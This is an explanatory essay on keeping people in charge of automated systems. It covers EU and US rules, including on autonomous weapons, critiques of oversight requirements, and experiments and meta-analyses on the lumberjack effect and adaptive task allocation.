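- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
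- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

Organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

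Elsewhere, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. A hospital could let software order a drug automatically if a physician could monitor and stop it. The article also does not set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A company can train staff about automation bias without making them less prone to it.

The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply to systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

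### Autonomous weapons

US defence policy is less specific about what the person must be able to do. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It permits such weapons, and Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The required judgment can therefore come before the weapon selects a target, when a commander decides where and when to use it.

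Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or request instructions. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and aircraft from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle unaided. Inagaki made the same argument from lack of time about aborted takeoffs. The exemption for these defensive systems covers only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, not people.

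Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of these weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In a letter the same month, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if a fast rewrite weakened testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

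The same month, a Senate committee approved more detailed rules than the House committee's. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate draft would require systems that operators can supervise, interrupt and control manually, along with records of how each system selected its targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban fully reserves the judgment for people, because no improvement in accuracy would lift it. Neither committee's version was certain to become law.

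The military case for more autonomy rests partly on the number of people that drones require. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike needs three to six people for a single small drone. It argues that once armies use far more drones, people will not be able to keep up with the volume of data or the speed of decisions. But it also recommends that the directive cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drones that hit them. If the Pentagon agreed, machines would make more of the decisions, but more of those machines would need approval from senior officials.

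People also disagree about who may decide which judgments are reserved for people. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The June memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that the military depends on. Someone could agree with Anthropic about autonomous weapons and still think the decision belongs to elected officials, or accept the government's authority in general and still think a supplier may refuse to take part.

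Countries are not close to agreeing on international rules for these weapons. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November ended without a firm commitment to limit them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

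### The case for removing the person

Supporters of full automation point to a long record of statistical rules outperforming expert judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing the two, mostly from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

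Having an expert review the machine's decisions doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both, because the reviewer will overturn some correct decisions. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. If all errors are equally bad, she improves the results only if

$$e\,c \;>\; (1-e)\,o$$

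Suppose she corrects half of the software's mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases, she removes 10 percentage points of error and adds 4. If a better version is wrong in only 4%, she removes 2 points and adds 4.8, so the error rate rises to 6.8%. She does more harm than good once the software's error rate falls below about 9%, even though her work has not changed. She might learn to overrule the better version less often, but she would then probably catch fewer of its mistakes.

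The hospital could still use her where she has information that the software lacks, or where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The calculation is an argument against a rule that a person must approve everything.

Driverless taxis are the best example of doing without such a rule. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's record over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for or with Waymo, but the differences are large. Deaths are too rare for this mileage to settle whether the cars also prevent them. A person in the driver's seat would have to watch for hours in case the car needed help within a second or two. Waymo still employs people to provide guidance when the software has low confidence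 in how to proceed, but they don't drive the cars.

Responsibility can also move to the company. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still putting into effect, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how an authorised car drives itself. A company answers for the car's driving, and the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The Act settles who is answerable before anything goes wrong, which Matthias and Sparrow thought would be difficult. This may not satisfy someone who wants an individual to blame.

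Driving suits full automation unusually well because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and companies can count them. The kidney rules took years of argument because people disagreed about what counted as a good result, and no safety record could have resolved that disagreement.

### Green on rules that legitimise flawed systems

The legal scholar Ben Green opposes relying on human oversight because he thinks people mostly cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, not because he wants more automation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others try to make the official's involvement meaningful, for example by requiring explanations. Green's argument depends on evidence about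 how well people catch machines' mistakes.

If Green is right, the rules do harm as well as failing to help. A government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm for deciding who stays in jail before trial, point to the judge who makes the final decision, and treat the flaws as dealt with. The judge's presence also shifts attention away from the officials who bought the algorithm and the company that sold it. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its planned oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review the proposal before going ahead. Some systems would fail this test, and the agency could not use them.

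One reply is that people are there to do more than catch mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as giving reasons, treating the person affected with respect, taking responsibility, and slowing a process down. A benefits officer who rarely spots a wrong calculation may still be able to explain it and pass on an appeal. But the paper also warns lawmakers against assuming that adding a person to a machine gives the best of both, which it calls the "MABA-MABA trap" after the Fitts list. It says the law should specify the person's role and provide what that role requires.

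Legislators might repeal an oversight rule and never pass the stricter review that Green wants, leaving no check instead of a weak one. His proposal also takes time and expertise, which small agencies may lack. Still, legislators could add his demand for evidence to the existing rules without repealing anything. For example, Article 14 would be much stronger if companies had to measure how often overseers catch planted mistakes.

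### Elish on operators who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that, after an accident, human operators can take the blame for failures they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and much early attention went to their error. Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots, suddenly in control,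 stalled the aircraft.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off when its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

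However, investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. An operator can have some control and still bear more than a fair share of the blame. If operators never faced consequences, they might have less reason to pay attention. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island went on to criticise the training, the control room, the companies and the regulator, which shows that a thorough inquiry can correct an early focus on the operator. Elish's cases show that blame is sometimes misplaced, but they don't show how often this happens.

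Her argument is a problem for anyone who wants a person in charge mainly so that someone can be held accountable. If that person has no time, information or authority to change the outcome, the law provides someone to punish but makes no one responsible for the decision. Legislators can give operators real control or, as in Britain, move liability to the company.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

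Researchers could settle some of these disputes by measuring whether a reviewer corrects more mistakes than she adds. They could test Green's claim about legitimacy by checking whether agencies buy flawed algorithms more often where the law accepts a human signature as a safeguard. They could also test whether making companies liable leads them to build safer cars.

No amount of evidence would settle other disputes. Suppose a later version of the sepsis software raised as many false alarms as the nurse but missed 3 cases in 100, while she missed 5. Keeping the decision with her would mean two more missed cases for every 10,000 patients. One patient might accept that risk to have a person decide, while another might think it indefensible. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a person's decision is worth the extra harm, and about who is entitled to choose.

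Debates about autonomous weapons often mix objections to weapons that people cannot control with objections to any weapon that targets people autonomously. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit both autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Engineers could in principle meet the objection about control by building a more predictable weapon, but the proposed ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

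## Does more automation cost awareness and the ability to take over?

Laws that put a person in charge of a machine depend on that person still understanding the situation when it is time to step in. Many human factors researchers think this becomes less likely as the machine does more. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve results and reduce workload while the machine works properly. When it fails, they expect worse results than with simpler automation, because people have lost situation awareness. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

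### Two early experiments

Psychologists call someone who watches a process that a machine controls "out of the loop". In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied such people using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. In one condition, people made decisions without help. In the other four, the expert system recommended an option, acted if the person approved, acted unless the person vetoed it, or acted alone. Then the system failed, and people had to decide by themselves.

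After the failure, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the conditions, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone who has to choose a route must work out what the information means more fully than someone who only watches the choice. People who kept more control lost less awareness, which suggested that an intermediate level of automation might be best.

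A later experiment had more complicated results. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), 30 students played a game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

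Each student played four ten-minute rounds. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked about the situation. The experiment covered ten levels of automation, and the table shows three of them.

| Level | Who plans | Who chooses | Who carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
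| Action support | Student | Student | Both | Many boxes handled, and good recovery after a failure |
| Batch processing | Student | Student, who lines up several boxes in advance | Computer | Many boxes handled, but poor recovery |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed and better understanding, but poor recovery |

Students recovered poorly when they had been lining up boxes in advance, perhaps because they were thinking about future moves and paying less attention to the present. When the computer chose what to do, they understood the game better but still took over badly. This doesn't fit the simple version of the theory, in which automation lowers awareness and low awareness makes people worse at taking over.

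Endsley has since argued that automation can free people to take in more information, but that they lose this advantage when other tasks compete for their attention. The students had only one task. A nurse with eight patients would probably spend the time that software saved her on another patient.

### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most of the original papers did not report how large their effects were, so the researchers used ranks:

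1. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom.
2. They ranked the same conditions by result, and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, known as Kendall's tau.
4. They averaged the correlations, counting every experiment equally, and tested whether the average differed from zero.

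To calculate tau, researchers compare every pair of conditions. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *C* the number in which the more automated condition had the higher result, and *D* the number in which it had the lower result. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, the version of tau that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N\,(C+D)}}$$

Suppose a hospital tests three versions of its sepsis software. The first lists possible causes, the second makes a diagnosis, and the third also orders the drug. When the software fails, staff who used the first version do significantly better than those who used the second or third, and those two groups don't differ significantly. Staff do worse with the more automated version in two of the three pairs, and the other pair is a tie, so tau is −2/√6, or −0.82.

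Tau measures how consistently results change with automation, not how much. It would be the same whether staff using the more automated versions took ten seconds or ten minutes longer to respond. An experiment with two conditions can score only 1, −1 or 0. If small experiments miss real differences, the resulting ties pull the average towards zero.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Individual results |
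|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 negative, 2 zero, 2 positive |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

All four averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence is much stronger for the benefit than for the costs. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance was below .001 for routine performance, .031 for return-to-manual performance, .049 for situation awareness and .056 for workload. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would double these probabilities, and only the one for routine performance would then fall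 below the usual threshold of .05.

The measure of situation awareness was also broad. It included direct questions about the situation and errors such as following a machine's wrong advice. Someone can make that error for reasons other than poor awareness, for example because checking takes too long.

The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that few studies of experienced operators in realistic settings were available at the time.

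### When the machine starts choosing the action

In the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, Onnasch and her colleagues found that the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to .68, while the correlation with return-to-manual performance was −.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once the machine chooses for them. A hospital worried about whether staff can take over should therefore keep them involved in choosing and carrying out treatment.

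However, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Their correlations were −1 and −.82, an average of about −.91. The same three researchers, Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, ran both, and Onnasch and Manzey also worked on the meta-analysis. Without these two experiments, the average for the other seven weakens from −.34 to about −.17. The figure of −.90 also measures only how consistently ability declines, so it doesn't show that the loss is nearly complete.

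The idea is still plausible, because people tend to remember things better when they produced them themselves. An experiment on firing weapons, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), also gives it some support. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire, pilots responded faster to events on a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation. But the automation was working at the time, so the result doesn't show how well they would have taken over if it had failed.

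The students in Kaber and Endsley's study, by contrast, understood the game better when the computer made the choice. Carrying out the actions themselves seemed to help them recover. A physician who chooses the drug but never sets up the infusion might therefore keep her judgment and still struggle when the pump fails.

### Workload

Automation lowers workload less reliably than designers might expect. In the meta-analysis, only half of the experiments that collected workload ratings found that workload fell with more automation. Eight experiments also measured how well people did on a second task while the automation worked. Performance improved with automation in three and did not change in the other five.

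The average correlation may understate how much automation reduces workload, because the meta-analysis seems to conflict with one of the original papers. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the fuller account of the experiment with the coloured boxes, reports that workload was lower when the computer selected the option. Onnasch and her colleagues recorded a strong correlation in the opposite direction (.80) for the same experiment. If the sign is wrong, correcting it would change the average from −.24 to about −.38.

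The results are mixed partly because automation changes the work as well as reducing it. Kaber and Endsley point out that someone monitoring an automated plant has less to control but may have many more components to watch.

Automation can lower awareness by lowering workload. When software takes over a task, people can turn their attention to something else, and they then know less about that task. Qing Tao's experiments on emergency procedures in nuclear plants fit this explanation. Operators used procedures on paper, in electronic form or in a more automated computer system. With more automation, they performed better and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness fell. A hospital that uses the time saved to give each nurse more patients should expect a greater loss of awareness than one that lets nurses spend some of that time keeping up with what the software is doing.

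### A test with nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures by hand or with software that did progressively more of the work.

Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the valves that relieve pressure in the plant. The crew, or the software, opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed. One relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue, and the operators were supposed to close a separate block valve. Later, an electrical failure, a leak or another disturbance brought the relief system into use again, and the reactor then shut down automatically. If the crew had not dealt with the stuck valve, the plant would cool too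 fast and lose coolant.

Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response time or how well crews dealt with the fault.

Other work by the same researchers had already made them sceptical. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier experiment with automated procedures in a French simulator. Automation made routine work more efficient, but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software.

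They also reanalysed a 1998 experiment in which three specialists had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. The researchers tried to reproduce the classification by counting what the automatic devices did and for how long. Depending on the formula they used, they could give a scenario almost any classification. Degree of automation may therefore be much harder to rank in a working plant, where automatic devices act at different times on different parts of the process, than in an experiment designed around it.

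Wickens and Onnasch's team rejected the conclusion from the nuclear study. Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- **The aid did not fail.** The fault was in the plant's valve. The software neither disappeared nor gave wrong instructions.
- **The awareness measure was unsuitable.** After the scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of specialists. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
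- **The researchers discounted the operators' own reports.** Crews said they felt more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- **Eight crews may have been too few** to reveal a real difference in performance after the fault.
- **There was no measure of routine performance**, so the study could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objection about the valve is the most serious. If hospital software helps staff treat kidney failure, a patient whose kidneys fail tests how useful the software is. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the software itself to fail. Similarly, more help with a fault in the plant could easily improve how a crew handles it, even if the same crew could not cope without that help.

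But the valve also stopped the software from completing its procedure, which is how operators often experience automation failure. Endsley accepts the other four objections but thinks the fault was representative of many real ones. The study is therefore useful evidence about automation that stops when it meets an obstacle. It doesn't show how crews would respond if the software carried on and gave them a wrong step.

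Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in a reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and added data from two more scenarios to address the complaint about sample size. They calculated that the larger test had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and it again found no effect on response time or performance. This answers most of the complaint about sample size. They defended the awareness measure less successfully. It avoids interrupting the crew, but it can't show what operators knew at the moment the valve stuck.

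Other studies in realistic settings don't settle the matter. None of those that Jamieson and Skraaning collected found a significant decline in performance after a failure, but several were so small that they could have missed a real effect of moderate size. One, on routing drones, had six participants. In another, 20 air traffic controllers used software that predicted conflicts between aircraft. They did better with the software than by hand when it worked and tended to do worse when it was unreliable, but the latter difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = .14).

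### What counts as a failure

After this exchange, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had been defining failure too narrowly. In most experiments, they thought, an automated function suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. Real accidents are often more complicated. They proposed several categories of failure, which the table applies to the sepsis software.

| Kind of failure | Example |
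|---|---|
| Part of the automation breaks down | The server crashes and the alerts stop |
| The automation works as programmed but has bad data, or meets a situation its designers did not foresee | A loose sensor reports a normal temperature, so the software reports no problem |
| The automation and its users work badly together | The software switches to its settings for children without showing this on the screen |
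| People or organisations misuse it | A badly trained nurse turns the alerts off by accident |

Endsley objected that these categories mix causes with effects. The nurse may have turned off the alerts because the button was badly placed, in which case the hospital should blame the design. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, emphasizes the display even more. He argues that pilots need to see the autopilot's goal, whether it can achieve that goal, whether its data are valid, how close it is to its limits and how to intervene. On this view, a better display might make failures less harmful without reducing the degree of automation.

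How researchers define automation failure affects whether anyone can test the lumberjack effect. If they count only complete breakdowns of the aid, their results may not apply to a fault such as a loose sensor. If they count every bad outcome involving automation, the claim that automation causes harm when it "fails" becomes true almost by definition. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted a definition broad enough to include real accidents but precise enough for researchers to agree on what they had tested.

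The evidence can be narrow, as in driving experiments, which have mostly tested one kind of automation failure. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 studies in which driving automation failed. In 82, the automation entered a mode that the driver did not expect or could not see. Only two tested automation that worked as programmed but with wrong data or in the wrong circumstances.

Experiments also tend to make failures happen at random. At work, a machine often fails under conditions people can learn to recognize, such as bad weather or an unusual patient, so experienced staff know when to watch it more closely. Experiments may therefore overstate how much failures surprise experts. They could also understate the surprise, because a student who sees three failures in twenty minutes will be much more alert than a nurse who has seen none in two years.

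### What aircraft accidents can show

Accidents provide better evidence than student experiments that experienced professionals can lose track of automated systems. In the 1980s, a Boeing 747 gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, hiding the fault in the way Bainbridge had warned about, and the crew did not notice how serious the problem was until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft. It stalled and fell thousands of feet before they recovered. At Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 tried to take off without setting the wings correctly. The automatic warning they relied on did not sound, and only one person on board survived the crash.

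Less serious incidents show a similar pattern. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis of 143 incidents that people in aviation reported between 1986 and 1992. The most common error of awareness was a failure to monitor, usually because another task had distracted the crew.

Endsley classified 26 accidents and incidents from a review by MITRE, a US research organisation. She judged that 58% involved people who were out of the loop or had poor awareness, 27% involved confusion about the automation, and 36% involved difficulty directing it. Some cases belonged to more than one group.

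These lists can't show that more automation makes accidents more likely, because they leave out the flights on which automation prevented an accident. Suppose 900,000 flights use a lot of automation and eight of them crash, while 100,000 use little and two crash. Highly automated flights account for 80% of the crashes, but their crash rate is less than half that of the others. A fair comparison would also need to account for differences in aircraft, routes and weather.

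The lists also cannot show how often crews take over successfully. An autopilot that disconnects in cruise and leaves the pilot to fly by hand for ten minutes rarely leads to an investigation. Investigators also know how the flight ended, which may make them more likely to conclude that the crew had lost awareness. Accidents show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, and researchers can usefully reproduce the failures in a simulator. Researchers would also need records of ordinary flights to estimate how much risk each degree of automation adds.

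### Drivers and clinicians

Driving seems especially likely to produce a lumberjack effect. Endsley argues that high automation has greater drawbacks when the machine controls something continuously, as in steering a car, than when it works through a checklist. This could help explain why the nuclear crews coped well. Drivers also have much less training than pilots or reactor operators, and other activities distract them. In experiments, people with better situation awareness took over faster when automation ran into a problem. Driverless taxis avoid the handover because nobody in the car is expected to take over.

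A medical study by Jabbour and colleagues also found that clinicians treating respiratory failure made worse decisions when an AI deferred to them. The study did not compare different degrees of automation, so it does not show that a more powerful aid would impair people's decisions more.

### Choosing a degree of automation

A designer can be fairly confident that more automation will improve routine results if the machine is good at the task. It may also make people less aware of what is happening and less able to take over, but nobody can predict the size of these effects from the degree of automation alone. Onnasch and her colleagues found no middle level of automation that brought the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

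The right choice depends on how often the automation fails. Let *q* be the proportion of cases in which it does, *R* the average harm per case when it works, and *F* the average harm when it fails. More automation reduces total harm if

$$(1-q)(R_{\text{less}}-R_{\text{more}}) \;>\; q\,(F_{\text{more}}-F_{\text{less}})$$

Suppose the hospital is deciding whether its software should only diagnose sepsis or also order the drug. When the software works, 60 in 1,000 sepsis patients suffer serious harm if physicians order the drug and 50 if the software does. When the software fails, 100 in 1,000 suffer serious harm if physicians order the drug and 200 if the software does, because physicians who no longer order the drug themselves are slower to take over. Letting the software order the drug therefore harms fewer patients overall if it fails in fewer than about 9% of cases. If its failures harmed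 600 patients in 1,000 instead of 200, it would have to fail in fewer than about 2% of cases.

The published correlations describe ranks, so they can't supply these figures. The hospital would have to measure them by making the software fail in a simulator while experienced staff who had used it for some time also did their usual other work. It should try a crash, a false reading and a wrong order, since staff may handle one well and miss another. It should also test staff who have never used the software, to find out how much of the harm comes from automation and how much from the difficulty of the case.

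If staff take over badly, the hospital could have physicians choose the drug, or have the software choose it and physicians carry out the order. The work of Onnasch and her colleagues better supports the first option, and the experiment with the coloured boxes better supports the second, so the hospital should test both. It could also improve the display, or return the task to staff from time to time. For failures that leave too little time for anyone to take over, it would need the kind of automatic response Bainbridge recommended.

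## Does shifting tasks during the work help?

People who seldom do a task themselves may be unprepared when the software doing it fails. One remedy is to hand the task back to them for a while, which adaptive allocation can do. It can also take tasks away when people have too much to do. Its supporters therefore expect it to lighten work at busy times and improve monitoring of the automation. To test whether the shifting itself helps, researchers have to compare it with automation that stays on throughout or comes on at a set time. Comparing it with unaided work isn't enough, because automation might help even without shifting.

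### Ten minutes of manual work

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested how well people monitored software in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, people did a tracking task, managed fuel, and watched for failures in the software that monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring badly took it over. In the comparison groups, the software kept the task throughout.

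All the groups noticed few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups noticed significantly more failures than before. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. In their 2020 review, they found no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive allocation helps people deal with failed automation.

The experiment is good evidence that a short period of manual work can improve monitoring, but it doesn't show that the timing has to respond to the person, because monitoring also improved in the group that got the engine task back at a preset time. A hospital could do the same under a fixed allocation by having nurses screen patients by hand at set times, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. The comparison groups had no break in their routine, so the interruption itself may have made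 people more alert.

### Adaptive against fixed allocation

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, examined how much a machine does and for how long. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* appears to describe the same experiment, in which thirty people controlled a simulation while monitoring a gauge as a second task. The researchers used five levels of automation and switched the automation on for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100% of the time.

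The share of time with automation had the most influence on workload and on how well people monitored the gauge. It had little effect on situation awareness or the main task, which depended more on the level of automation. Alternating between manual and automated work may therefore help manage workload without much effect on the main task. But the automation followed a timetable, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a trigger would lead to better-timed switches.

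Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, did use a trigger. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground robot on simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets the drone found, steered the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever a symbol on the map moved.

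Each person completed four missions under each of three arrangements. In the manual missions, they had no help. In the fixed missions, software took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it took over at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes by then. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of each mission.

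| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive missions had significantly better results than the fixed ones for map changes and workload, though not for the questions. But the two arrangements were almost identical in practice, because people fell below the threshold in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions and the software then took over halfway through, as it did in the fixed missions. Leaving out the people who did not need help did not change the statistical conclusions.

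Help tailored to the individual therefore can't explain the gap between 42.9% and 57.8%, which is about two more map changes noticed out of 16. The gap may be due to chance or to an unnoticed difference between the missions. The experiment is much better evidence that the software helped than that the trigger helped.

A fairer test would give everyone the same amount of help and vary only whether it came when they needed it. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2003 experiment that did this with students on a tracking task. One group got help when recordings of their brain activity indicated rising workload. Another got help on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third got it at random. The students whose help matched their workload tracked better than both other groups and reported lower workload. This is probably the best evidence that timing matters, although the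 task was very simple.

The same review covers four other experiments that compared adaptive with fixed allocation:

| Task | Trigger | Performance with adaptive allocation | Workload with adaptive allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding threats with a ground robot (2010) | Number of targets | Better at finding threats, no difference in noticing map changes | No significant difference |
| Analysing images from several drones (2011) | Recent performance | Better at analysing images, mixed results on other tasks | Lower |
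| A follow-up on the drone images (2012) | Recent performance | Faster and more accurate | No significant difference |
| Finding targets with several vehicles (2011) | Number of vehicles | No difference | Lower |

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive allocation is likely to produce a higher workload than fixed automation. This is surprising, because none of these four experiments found an increase, and neither did the 2003 and 2009 experiments.

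Their concern about the downsides of switching has better support. In another experiment with ground robots, switching made performance worse when people were already busy, perhaps because it distracted them. This is a serious problem for adaptive allocation, because its supporters most want the system to step in when people are busy.

It also matters which task is shifted. In a 2005 simulation of air traffic control, adaptive help worked better for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysis and decisions. A 2013 experiment found that help matched to the mental demands of the work improved performance more than fixed automation did. Poorly matched help was much less effective and sometimes increased workload. For example, an air traffic controller struggling to work out which aircraft will come too close to each other might gain little from software that tunes her radio.

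### Pooling 35 studies

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies published since 2000. She measured their results with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. Leaving out the correction, the formula is

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with adaptive allocation}-\text{average in the comparison condition}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

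For workload, she reversed the sign so that a positive number always means an improvement.

| Outcome | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety, including situation awareness and handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive allocation does better than about 64% of people in the comparison condition, and a *g* of 0.50 means better than about 69%. Gains of this size would be useful in a hospital or control room.

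However, the studies could compare adaptive allocation with either fixed automation or manual work. If half of them compared it with manual work and found an average gain of 0.70, and the other half compared it with fixed automation and found no gain, the overall average would still be 0.35. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether a hospital that already has fixed automation should replace it. Johnson also counted operator-switched systems as adaptive, so the averages don't separate adaptive from adaptable allocation.

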